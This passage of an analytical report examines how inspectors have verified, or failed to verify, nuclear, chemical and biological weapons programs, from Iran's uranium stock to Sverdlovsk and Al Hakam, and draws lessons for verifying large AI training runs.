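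In a report of November 13, 2026, Grossi wrote that the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's enriched uranium more than a year earlier, meaning the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors rely on earlier figures. The agency cannot verify the location of the 440.9 kg or the other 8,599.6 kg, or conclude that Iran has diverted none of it. Its monthly check of the highly enriched stock is now about 17 months overdue. Inspectors have returned to the Bushehr power station, including in June and September 2026, but Bushehr was never the main worry. It runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

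The IAEA has satellite pictures and opinions instead of measurements. It has seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the uranium was still near there, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency does not know the exact location of the new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. The US State Department has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

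None of this is evidence that Iran has diverted the uranium. Iran says it cannot discuss restarting inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. A state hiding bomb material would refuse access, but so might one that had just been bombed and feared that inspection data would help the next attack, so the refusal is weak evidence of cheating, though its consequences are alarming. The Board took a stricter view of Iran's legal duties and referred the country to the Security Council in September 2026.

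If inspectors return, they will have to find the cylinders and measure them again. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, less than a tenth of the stock, contains one significant quantity. If 42 kg were missing, Iran could have hidden it, or it could be under the rubble of a bombed plant. Swabs might show whether anyone had since enriched uranium beyond 60%, if the IAEA knew which building to swab.

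## Chemical programs: precursors and breakdown products

Chemical weapons inspectors have no single test comparable to measuring uranium isotopes. A few residues come almost exclusively from weapons, but many others turn up wherever people make ink, pesticides or plastics. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that the nerve agent sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, colorless, odorless liquids, and that a plant making weapons can look much like one making harmless products. Inspectors usually need a sample to tell the difference.

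### Ingredients and remains

Investigators look for precursors, the ingredients of a weapon, and for breakdown products, the compounds that remain after the weapon decays. Thiodiglycol is both a precursor and a breakdown product of mustard gas. Manufacturers use it in inks and dyes, but one chemical step turns it into mustard gas, which turns back into thiodiglycol when it meets water. Thiodiglycol in soil could therefore come from a spill at an ink factory, a secret weapons plant or an old gas attack, and investigators have to judge the likely source from where they found it.

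Sarin leaves a much more specific trace. Its molecule has a phosphorus atom at the center, with a fluorine atom, a methyl group and an isopropyl group attached. Water soon strips off the fluorine, leaving isopropyl methylphosphonic acid (IMPA). Over years the isopropyl group comes off too, leaving methylphosphonic acid (MPA).

IMPA points to sarin because it keeps the isopropyl group from the isopropyl alcohol used to make sarin. VX, a more persistent nerve agent, has an ethyl group in that position and decays to ethyl methylphosphonic acid (EMPA). Once these groups fall off, both agents leave MPA, so MPA alone does not show which agent it came from. Riches (2013), in *Analysis of Polar Nerve Agent Hydrolysis Products*, writes that acids like IMPA and EMPA are quite stable in the environment and have no common natural sources. Valdez, Leif and colleagues (2019), in *Methylation protocol for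 the retrospective detection of isopropyl-, pinacolyl- and cyclohexylmethylphosphonic acids*, developed a way to detect low levels of IMPA and its counterparts from two other nerve agents in six types of soil.

| Trace | Weapon it can come from | Innocent sources |
|---|---|---|
| IMPA | Sarin | No common one |
| EMPA | VX | Few |
| MPA | Several nerve agents | Some flame retardants |
| Thiodiglycol | Mustard gas, before or after its use | Inks and dyes |
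| Chlorine | Chlorine gas | Water treatment, plastics, bleach |

### Libya's medicine factory

In the 1980s Libya built a large chemical plant in the desert at Rabta, southwest of Tripoli. The government called the project Pharma-150 and said the plant would make medicines. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Gas Plant a Murky Task*, published in January 1989, explains why photographs could not easily disprove this. Ten years earlier, analysts could pick out a chemical weapons plant by its tall ventilation stacks and large air filters. But stricter environmental and safety rules had since led ordinary chemical companies to install the same equipment, along with glass-lined pipes and pumps with double or triple seals. These features thus became much weaker evidence of weapons production, even without any effort by weapons makers to disguise their plants.

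Other details also cast doubt on Libya's claim that the plant made medicine. Anti-aircraft missiles surrounded the site, and the head of the US arms control agency said this would make it "the most heavily defended pharmaceutical plant in the world". American analysts believed it contained machine tools for making artillery shells, and foreign technicians who had worked there supported the American account. A chemical industry analyst asked why Libya would enter an oversupplied drug market from a remote stretch of desert.

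The purchases left a longer trail. *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (Helms, 1989) contains a chronology condensed from the West German government's own report. In July 1984 the West German embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that a German company, Imhausen, had a contract in Hong Kong for a pharmaceutical project. The secrecy and the choice of glass pipes instead of steel suggested a poison gas plant, possibly for Libya. In early 1986 an allied intelligence service reported that 100 tons of sodium fluoride, a possible source of the fluorine in sarin, might have gone from Belgium to Libya. Satellite pictures in August 1987 led West German intelligence to conclude that the new plant near Rabta was most likely a weapons factory.

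Helms, a US senator, counted 24 reports from West German intelligence about Libya's chemical weapons between April 1980 and January 1989. Chancellor Helmut Kohl was first briefed on the factory in October 1988. JTA's *West German Firm Admits Role in Helping Build Libyan Plant* reports that the head of Imhausen claimed not even to know where Libya was before he admitted his firm's role. By then the evidence was strong but entirely circumstantial. Libya confirmed that it had made chemical weapons only after it renounced its weapons programs in 2003, when it declared more than 20 metric tons of mustard gas. It then got international permission to convert Rabta into a real medicine factory.

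### How inspectors check ordinary chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements it. The treaty forbids members to make or use any toxic chemical as a weapon. It sorts certain chemicals into three lists, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and which plants inspectors visit.

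Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, including sarin, VX, mustard gas and their closest precursors. A member may hold no more than one metric ton of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 contains thiodiglycol and other chemicals with some commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Chlorine is not on any schedule, although Vaynman and Volpe's appendix gives it as an example of a Schedule 3 chemical.

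A plant that handles more than one metric ton of thiodiglycol a year must declare it, and one that handles more than ten is subject to inspection. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours. They compare purchases, production, sales and stocks, much as nuclear inspectors balance uranium accounts. They also check whether the pipes, tanks and ventilation suit the declared product. They can test any samples on site for scheduled chemicals, under rules that protect trade secrets. In a normal year, the OPCW visits about 240 of the several thousand industrial plants that qualify for inspection, so most go years without a visit.

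Even a Schedule 1 chemical can have an innocent origin. In September 1996 a liquid sprayed workers at a vinyl chloride plant in Louisiana and burned their skin, and tests later found sulfur mustard in it. The company also detected a nitrogen mustard in the plant's waste, and in 1998 its senior environmental engineer told state officials that the company still did not fully understand how it got there. The Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998) reports that the company, relying on advice from an OPCW spokesman, argued that an unavoidable by-product would not violate the treaty if it made up no more than 3% of the total product stream. An inspector who found sulfur mustard at the plant would therefore have needed to know how much there was and where in the process it formed.

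Routine inspections cover only declared plants. To reach an undeclared one, a member can request a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes against it. For more than 25 years after the treaty took effect, no member requested one.

### Soil from Birjinni

Eyewitnesses said that on August 25, 1988, Iraqi aircraft dropped three clusters of four bombs on Birjinni, a Kurdish village of about 30 houses in northern Iraq. Villagers had trouble breathing, their skin blistered, and at least four people died. Iraq denied such attacks. By 1992 Baghdad no longer controlled the area, and on June 10 a team from Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch took three samples from each of four bomb craters about 700 meters from the village.

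Chemists at Porton Down, a British defense laboratory, analyzed the samples by gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. Gas chromatography sends a vaporized sample through a long, thin tube, where compounds travel at different speeds. Mass spectrometry breaks each compound's molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by weight, producing a pattern that chemists can compare with that of a known substance.

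The six samples from two of the craters contained mustard gas, thiodiglycol or both, along with two lesser breakdown products of mustard gas and an explosive common in chemical munitions. The six from the other two contained IMPA and MPA, according to Human Rights Watch's *Scientific First* (1993). *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports IMPA levels of 6 to 200 parts per billion, so a kilogram of soil held at most a fifth of a milligram of it. Porton Down said it knew of no earlier case in which environmental residues had corroborated a suspected nerve agent attack.

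Thiodiglycol alone would have been ambiguous at a dye works, but it had no plausible innocent source in a bomb crater beside a mountain village, where it was found with traces of explosive. IMPA was strong evidence of a chemical weapon almost regardless of where it was found. The results also matched the earlier findings of doctors who examined dozens of Kurdish refugees in October 1988 and concluded that Iraq had bombed villages with mustard gas and at least one nerve agent they could not identify.

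The team worked for organizations that had already accused Iraq, and one member carried the soil home in his luggage, so a skeptic could doubt the evidence. The organizations did publish a dated record of everyone who had held the bags between the village and Porton Down, where a chemist opened them in February 1993. Samples from two victims' graves contained no trace of sarin or mustard gas, but the laboratory tested only about three grams of clothing. UN inspectors had by then found both agents in Iraq's stocks, and the soil added evidence that Iraq had used them on a village.

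### VX on Iraqi warheads

Iraq admitted that it had made VX but said it had never put any into weapons. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), the body responsible for eliminating Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, tested that account. In April 1997 its inspectors took samples from the production equipment and dump site that Iraq had declared, and an American laboratory found VX breakdown products in the samples. Iraq accepted these results, which supported its account.

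In spring 1998 the same laboratory examined fragments of 45 missile warheads that Iraq had blown up and buried in the desert. Iraq said 25 had contained biological agents and the other 20 a mixture of alcohols. The laboratory, on a US Army base in Maryland, found VX breakdown products in 11 of 46 samples, according to Disarmament Diplomacy. Iraq rejected the results, and Inter Press Service (1998) reported that Iraqi officials saw the choice of an American military laboratory as a sign of bias.

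UNSCOM ordered more tests, and the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) includes an expert report on the results. The American laboratory found no trace of chemical weapons in samples from 43 more fragments. French and Swiss laboratories received samples from 40 others. The Swiss found no trace either. The French found a possible nerve agent product in one sample, but said that it might have come from something else, such as detergent. All three laboratories found breakdown products of a decontaminant, a chemical for destroying toxic agents. The first 46 samples had contained no such products.

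The 21 experts who met in New York that October judged all the data valid but had no obvious explanation for the difference between the first set and the later ones. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if 11 in every 46 fragments carried VX residue, the probability of finding none in 43 others would be less than 1 in 100,000. Disagreement between countries' laboratories does not fully explain the difference either, because the American laboratory reported both a positive and a negative round. That laboratory rechecked its work and ruled out contamination. The fragments may have come from different warheads or had different histories after Iraq destroyed them.

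The decontaminant was also evidence against Iraq, because a container that had held only alcohol would not need detoxifying. The French experts suggested that Iraq might have used the decontaminant to destroy biological agents. Others replied that Iraq had declared these fragments to be from chemical warheads and had named different substances for its biological cleanup. The experts asked Iraq to explain the fragments' history. The question was still unsettled when inspectors left the country in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes.

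### One sample from Khartoum

On August 20, 1998, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, with thirteen cruise missiles, in retaliation for the bombing of two of its embassies in East Africa by Osama bin Laden's network. The CIA had reported that soil from near the factory contained O-ethyl methylphosphonothioic acid (EMPTA), a precursor of VX. Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, said that EMPTA had no commercial applications, did not occur naturally and was not a by-product of any other process. If he was right, finding it in soil would be strong evidence of work on VX.

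An OPCW spokesperson, however, said that EMPTA had legitimate commercial uses, according to Democracy Now!'s *Empta*. The Harvard Sussex Program noted that EMPTA also forms when VX decays, so its presence could not show that anyone was making VX at the factory. Some critics suggested that the laboratory had mistaken a related pesticide for EMPTA. That seems less likely. The chemist George Bizzigotti argued in an online discussion, *Oooops* (1998), that gas chromatography and mass spectrometry should distinguish the two.

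The factory's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned European laboratories to test samples from the ruins. None contained EMPTA or its breakdown product, EMPA. The researchers also added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and could recover less than 2% of it after five days. EMPA is much more durable and probably lasts for years, as the similar compound IMPA did at Birjinni, so its absence is stronger evidence than the absence of EMPTA. The American sample reportedly waited a month for analysis. If EMPTA had kept decaying at the same rate, less than one part in ten billion would have been left, although cold, dry storage might have slowed the decay.

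Idris had an obvious interest in the outcome, and the choice of where to collect his samples could have affected the results. But the American evidence was harder to check. The US government published no laboratory data, opposed a UN fact-finding mission and, according to Human Rights Watch, refused to let an independent laboratory analyze the soil. The sampling location was also unclear. Officials briefing reporters in 1998 said the soil came from the factory's grounds, but the 9/11 Commission, which later investigated the US response to al-Qaeda, said it came from the "vicinity" of the factory.

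The commission found that a White House intelligence adviser had warned before the strike that the government needed much better information about Al-Shifa. Senior State Department officials believed they had independent confirmation, but they were probably relying on the same report as the White House staff. President Clinton and his advisers continued to defend the decision, citing the soil evidence. The commission wrote that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

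What outsiders know could still fit either an innocent factory or a guilty one. A second portion of the soil, sealed at collection and tested elsewhere, might have narrowed the dispute considerably. The OPCW's rules require at least two approved laboratories to analyze any samples it sends away for testing.

### Chlorine in Sudan

Chlorine, the chemical at issue in a current dispute in Sudan, has even more innocent sources. In April 2025 the United States said it had determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its civil war, but it did not publish the evidence. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan’s Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) says the first public evidence for the charge came in October, when the broadcaster France 24 reported on two possible chlorine attacks in September 2024. Chlorine disperses quickly, and much of what it leaves behind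 is chloride, which is also in table salt. Investigators can look for unusual chlorinated compounds in wood and other materials, but they usually need the cylinder, pictures and witnesses as well.

Sudan denies the allegations and complained that Washington should have raised them through the OPCW, as the Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* reports. Sudan's health ministry said that field tests and medical reports showed no chemical contamination in Khartoum state, according to AFP's *Sudan says no evidence of chemical weapons use in Khartoum* (2025). Those tests began in April 2025, months after the alleged attacks, so a clean result is weak evidence that no one released chlorine in September 2024. The United States repeated its accusation at the OPCW's Executive Council in July 2026.

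The most recent evidence mainly concerns equipment. In September 2026, leaked documents and images appeared to show a stock of chlorine munitions. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Trove of documents reveals alleged chemical weapons stockpile in Sudan* (2026) said that images alone could not verify the stockpile, but that the signs were "strongly consistent with a chemical weapons program". Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, told The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) that the material seemed to show people converting gas canisters into munitions, which would itself breach the convention. The OPCW told The National that several countries had formally asked Sudan for clarification.

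Finding IMPA, a breakdown product of sarin, in a bomb crater is close to proof of a sarin attack, even without documents. Finding chlorine in a city that uses it to treat water is almost no evidence of a chlorine attack, so the case against Sudan depends much more on whether the canisters are real and who modified them.

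## Biological programs: an earlier case of hard-to-prove use

Growing bacteria for a weapon looks much like growing them for a vaccine. Workers put a small sample of a strain into a steel tank called a fermenter, add growth media (the nutrients that bacteria feed on), hold the tank at the right temperature and draw off the culture. Brewers and yeast makers do something similar. Even a lethal strain doesn't prove that a program is making weapons, because some vaccine makers grow dangerous bacteria and then kill them or neutralize their toxin.

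Iraq showed how quickly a plant could switch to weapons work. In 1990 it took over a factory at Daura that made foot-and-mouth vaccine for livestock. Between November and mid-January, the plant's six vaccine fermenters made about 5,400 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). UN inspectors later listed 79 Iraqi sites they needed to watch for biological work, including 35 universities and research centers and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies.

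Operators can also clean a plant without arousing suspicion, since every vaccine factory sterilizes its tanks between batches. Anthrax is harder to remove than most agents because its spores can survive for decades. But anthrax also infects livestock in many countries, so a few spores in the soil near a factory can have an innocent explanation, unlike a particle of 60% enriched uranium. This makes biology the older weapons field most like AI, where a data center operator can put the same chips to another use the day after a forbidden run ends.

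The comparison with AI training is limited because bacteria can escape, or a government can use them. People then get sick, and laboratories can identify the organism. A training run releases nothing comparable. A Soviet accident in 1979 showed how much evidence an escape can provide, though the cover story lasted 13 years.

### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million that was closed to foreigners. That October, a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident. When the United States raised the matter in March 1980, the Soviet news agency TASS answered that people had eaten tainted meat.

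The story was plausible because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city did die of it that April. Officials behaved as if meat were the cause, seizing uninspected meat at highway checkpoints and putting up posters that warned against it. Meanwhile, the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records.

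When American analysts reexamined satellite pictures and intercepted messages from that spring, they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city, and a visit by the Soviet defense minister. These were signs of an emergency at a suspicious site, but a frightening outbreak of any origin might have produced some of them.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime advocate of a ban on biological weapons, to review its evidence on the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He was skeptical because most of the evidence came secondhand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living there at the time had noticed nothing extraordinary. Washington's credibility also suffered after it accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow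 rain" in Southeast Asia, and Meselson helped show that the samples were bee droppings.

In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet doctors to present their account in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and said all 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. Meselson called the tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. The Soviet side had chosen which autopsy data to show, and outsiders could not visit the city to check.

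The meat story lost credibility as the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1990 Russian journalists began printing interviews with local doctors who doubted it. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the outbreak had come from an accident at a military biological installation. Russian pathologists had also kept notes and tissue from the autopsies they performed in 1979. The damage was between the victims' lungs, as it is when people inhale spores. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a review of such incidents, notes that natural anthrax nearly always infects the skin, and that inhaled anthrax should raise suspicion of a deliberate event.

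### The wind on April 2

Meselson got into Sverdlovsk with a team in June 1992 and returned the next year. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, rebuilt the missing records from gravestones, the pathologists' notes, a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to pay compensation, and interviews with relatives, friends and survivors.

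They then worked out where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, and 60 of them had probably been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended a reservists' course at an army base inside the strip. The course began on Monday, April 2, so they could hardly have caught the disease there before then. Livestock also died in six villages along the same line, the farthest about 50 km away.

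The date came from weather records at the city's airport. The wind blew along that line from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. on April 2, and in the rest of the month it did so in fewer than 2% of observations. The first recorded patient fell ill on April 4. If bad meat had been the cause, cases would have appeared where it was sold and cooked, and it is very hard to see why they would line up with one day's wind.

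The map also offered an explanation for why sheep in one village began dying on April 5, before the first recorded human death on April 8. If sheep and people breathed the same spores on April 2, the sheep may have died sooner. The order of the deaths had favored the Soviet account because it looked like a disease passing from animals to people. One question remains open because a document mentions the slaughter of a sheep in another village on March 28, before the wind could have carried spores there. The team found no record that the animal had anthrax.

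American analysts also erred, attributing the early deaths to inhaled spores and the later ones to infected meat because people kept dying for weeks. Experiments on monkeys show that spores can stay in the lungs for many weeks before causing disease, so a single release is enough to explain both.

### What the escape left open

Proof that spores had escaped from Compound 19 did not prove that the Soviet Union had a weapons program there. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had joined, permits defensive research, and officers at the compound said they had been improving a vaccine. The size of the release therefore mattered, because a vaccine laboratory would be unlikely to lose kilograms of spores.

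Meselson and colleagues estimated the size of the release from deaths in the pipe shop of a ceramics factory 2.8 km downwind, where about 2% of the workers died. If people vary greatly in their resistance, nine inhaled spores each could have killed that many, and the release would have contained about 4 billion spores, or a few milligrams. If everyone is equally susceptible, the estimate is 150 times larger, or nearly a gram. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons program, said that he and other experts "hooted" at this estimate. They thought the release must have involved pounds of anthrax.

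The geographic evidence could not show whether Compound 19 had been mass-producing anthrax or only using it to test vaccines. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet program who defected to the United States in 1992, said the compound had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Western inspectors never got inside to check. In 1998 a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, still denied the story and said the laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines.

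Much later, Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, recovered nearly all the DNA of the bacterium from the preserved tissue of two victims. They looked for added genes, drug resistance and other signs of engineering and found none. The strain's close relatives include a Russian vaccine strain. Yevstigneyev had argued that several strains were present, which he thought ruled out a single military release. Sahl and colleagues found no mixture in their two samples, though these are weak evidence about the other victims.

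Thirty-seven years after the deaths, scientists could say precisely what had killed two of the patients. But it was an ordinary wild strain, which could have come from a weapons plant, a vaccine laboratory or an infected cow. An engineered strain would have been much stronger evidence, because a cow would not naturally catch a strain with drug-resistance genes added in a laboratory.

### Al Hakam's animal feed

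In 1988, Iraq began building Al Hakam, a complex in the desert southwest of Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told UNSCOM's inspectors that the plant made single-cell protein, an animal feed made of dried microbes. This feed is a real product, and making it requires fermenters.

Inspectors disagreed about Al Hakam. According to a former UNSCOM official's account, relayed by CBW Events, a website on chemical and biological weapons, an internal inspection report from 1994 concluded that neither Al Hakam nor the vaccine plant at Daura could produce biological weapons. UNSCOM's own analysts were furious, and Iraq later admitted that it had made biological agents at both sites.

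UNSCOM's April 1995 report (United Nations, 1995) lists fine air filters on a building that supposedly housed only animals, and a layout better suited to a military site than to a feed factory. Iraq said the filters stopped animal diseases from spreading. It had also kept foreign contractors away and falsified a fermenter's paperwork to show a different destination. Each of these details could have had an innocent explanation, as could Libya's ventilation equipment at Rabta.

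The growth media were harder to explain. In 1988 an Iraqi state purchasing office imported nearly 39 tons of them, and Iraq said they were for hospital laboratories, which use only small amounts to identify infections.

| | What Iraqi hospitals used | What Iraq imported in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Less than 200 kg a year | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Packaging | Usually 0.1 to 1 kg | Drums of 25 to 100 kg |
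| Types | Many | A few, all suitable for growing anthrax or botulinum |

At that rate the hospitals would have needed about 195 years to use the shipment, which the manufacturer guaranteed for four or five. Iraq called the order a one-time mistake. UNSCOM found 22 tons still in storage. Iraq said it had distributed the other 17 tons to hospitals in regions where rioters destroyed all of it after the war, along with the records. It had sent none to Baghdad, where there were no riots. Iraq produced delivery documents but later admitted it had "recreated" them. UNSCOM also learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which undermined Iraq's claim of a one-time mistake.

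This was a rough form of material accountancy that used foreign suppliers' records in place of an opening inventory. It could not show what Iraq had grown, but it left Iraq unable to explain believably where the media had gone. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, describes a review in autumn 1994 in which UNSCOM tried to match equipment and media to known uses and became more suspicious of Al Hakam.

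The method worked partly because Iraq had so little legitimate industry that could have used the imports. Thirty-nine tons of growth media would have stood out much less in a country with large vaccine and drug companies, just as a huge power draw stands out less in a country with many data centers. Growth media also get used up, whereas a forbidden training run leaves the number of AI chips unchanged.

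### The admissions of 1995

In March 1995 Iraq still claimed that its biological program had consisted only of ten people doing defensive research. On July 1 it admitted to an offensive program that had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting any into weapons. On August 7 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs for long periods, left Baghdad for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and blamed Kamel for hiding the truth.

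The defection accounts for only part of what Iraq disclosed. Iraq made its first admission before the defector left, after months of questions about the media. Sanctions probably played a part too, since Iraq's deputy prime minister had told UNSCOM in May that his government would address the biological question if it saw progress toward lifting them. The defection brought out the rest, including a large cache of documents that UNSCOM collected on August 20.

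Routine monitoring contributed much less to exposing Iraq's program. UNSCOM's team inspected Al Hakam more than 20 times between April and October 1995, and the site was under camera surveillance. But Iraq said it had destroyed its remaining agent in 1991, and cameras installed after that could record only what the plant was doing at the time. Residue was more useful once inspectors had a declaration to test it against. In 1998 they reported anthrax spores on the remains of at least seven missile warheads. Iraq had declared five, and it changed its account again.

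Iraq's false denial about Al Hakam also made it easier for some governments to believe later charges, such as the claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories, which it turned out not to have.

### Four visits to Biopreparat

The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons program inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially made drugs and vaccines. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described work on plague and other agents. American and British intelligence had suspected a Soviet program, but not one this large or hidden behind civilian institutes.

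The United States and Britain privately confronted the Soviet Union in May 1990. According to a presentation by CISSM (2013), a security research center at the University of Maryland, Alibek, then still a senior Biopreparat official, took the draft Soviet reply to a deputy foreign minister, who told him he knew none of it was true. Alibek later called the reply "a lie from beginning to end".

Moscow let an American and British team visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts kept the visitors out of some laboratories, citing quarantine rules, and argued over access to a chamber built for setting off explosions in a cloud of germs. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, a technical staff member said scientists there were working on smallpox, which by international agreement only two laboratories, in Moscow and Atlanta, could hold. Senior officials contradicted him.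 At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts described milling machines as equipment for grinding salt. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later wrote that the visitors had not received credible explanations.

The team went home more certain than before but could not prove the case to skeptics. A state may study dangerous germs, and test how they spread through air, to defend itself. The most damaging evidence was one sentence from a technician. The team knew from Pasechnik's information which rooms and machines to ask about, but that did not help once the hosts had denied everything.

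Alibek had helped host the visitors. After he defected, he described the scale of the program, including a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan built to replace Sverdlovsk. According to Wampler and Blanton, the plant could have produced an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Kazakhstan, by then independent, had no reason to protect the secret, so American officials and scientists were able to enter the plant in 1995. Defectors can exaggerate, and their hosts may want them to, but Yeltsin had already conceded the main point.

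In September 1992 Russia promised Britain and the United States unlimited access to its non-military biological sites, with sampling and interviews, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Visits to military sites were left to working groups. British and American officials visited four facilities in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a government answer in the UK Parliament. The arrangement then gradually lapsed without any visits to the military laboratories.

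### What exposed the programs

Purchases, insiders and an accident did far more to expose these programs than anything inspectors found at production sites. Iraq's purchases of growth media discredited its cover story for Al Hakam, and Hussein Kamel's defection forced it to hand over its documents. Pasechnik and Alibek described Biopreparat from the inside. At Sverdlovsk, the evidence came from the accident's victims, local doctors, pathologists who kept their samples, and eventually the president of Russia.

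This is not a fair test of biological sampling, though, because no Western inspector has swabbed Compound 19 and the 1991 visitors saw what their hosts let them see. Sampling at production sites might have revealed more with the access that nuclear inspectors had in North Korea. The record does show that governments had to act on other evidence, and that full admissions came only when the Soviet state had collapsed or Iraq was desperate to end sanctions. Britain and the United States had excellent information about Biopreparat from 1989, yet Moscow kept denying the program for more than two years.

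Two of the three sources of evidence carry over to AI. Chip sales leave records, as sales of growth media did, and a large training run needs engineers, any of whom might disclose it. The accident does not carry over well. An owner's use of a forbidden model might expose it, but only after the training run had finished, whereas the reference case requires a declaration beforehand.

### A treaty without inspectors

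The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not set up a body to inspect for violations. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its soil, and Western governments thought the ban worth having without them, since the United States had already renounced its program in 1969. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action over Sverdlovsk.

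After the Cold War, members tried to add verification. An expert group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and identified 21 possible measures (Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, 1993). A second group then spent more than six years drafting a protocol that would have created an organization similar to the OPCW. Members would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants to this organization. Its inspectors would have made short visits, announced well in advance, and could have investigated suspected violations.

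On July 25, 2001, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support the draft protocol and that further changes to the text would not help. His main objections were that the protocol would not make it easier to tell whether a state was complying, would expose American work on defenses against germ weapons, and would put companies' trade secrets at risk. He also argued that the methods that had worked for other kinds of weapons did not suit biological ones. In December the United States tried to end the group's mandate, and the conference broke up without agreement.

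The cases strongly support the first reason. UNSCOM could go anywhere in Iraq without notice and had the backing of sanctions, yet it took four years to get an admission. The protocol's inspectors would have had far weaker powers. A Pentagon project had also recently built a small working germ plant in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, which showed how little there might be for inspectors to find.

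Supporters of the protocol replied that it did not need to catch every cheater. Al Hakam is evidence for them too, because inspectors can check a declaration against invoices and follow up on each false answer. Inspectors discredited Iraq's story this way long before anyone had physical proof. The American objection was stronger against the claim that visits could certify a country as innocent than against the more modest hope that they would make lying harder. The second and third reasons, about secrets, would have applied however well the inspections worked.

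The deadlock lasted until 2022, when members set up a working group whose topics include compliance and verification. Dando and Whitby (2025) thought the convention was unlikely to be strengthened quickly, and expected that it would eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system, but he gave few details.

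The working group finished its ninth session on August 21, 2026. By then members had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, praised "huge progress" but warned that without a deal the process risked "imploding". The group's last session is due to run from December 7 to 11, and a review conference follows in 2027. Almost all of the verification text is settled, but it covers only what members would discuss in future talks on verification, and does not create inspectors or oblige anyone to admit them.

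## What a large AI data center shows from outside

A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips, each using about as much electricity as an average American home, along with buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. A fermenter for germ weapons, by contrast, can fit inside an ordinary vaccine factory.

AI training therefore leaves traces. Outsiders can often find the site, estimate how much computing it can do and follow some of its chips back to the factory. But this is evidence of capacity, which is lawful in the reference case, where the two rival states only have to declare their large training runs.

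### How much power a large run needs

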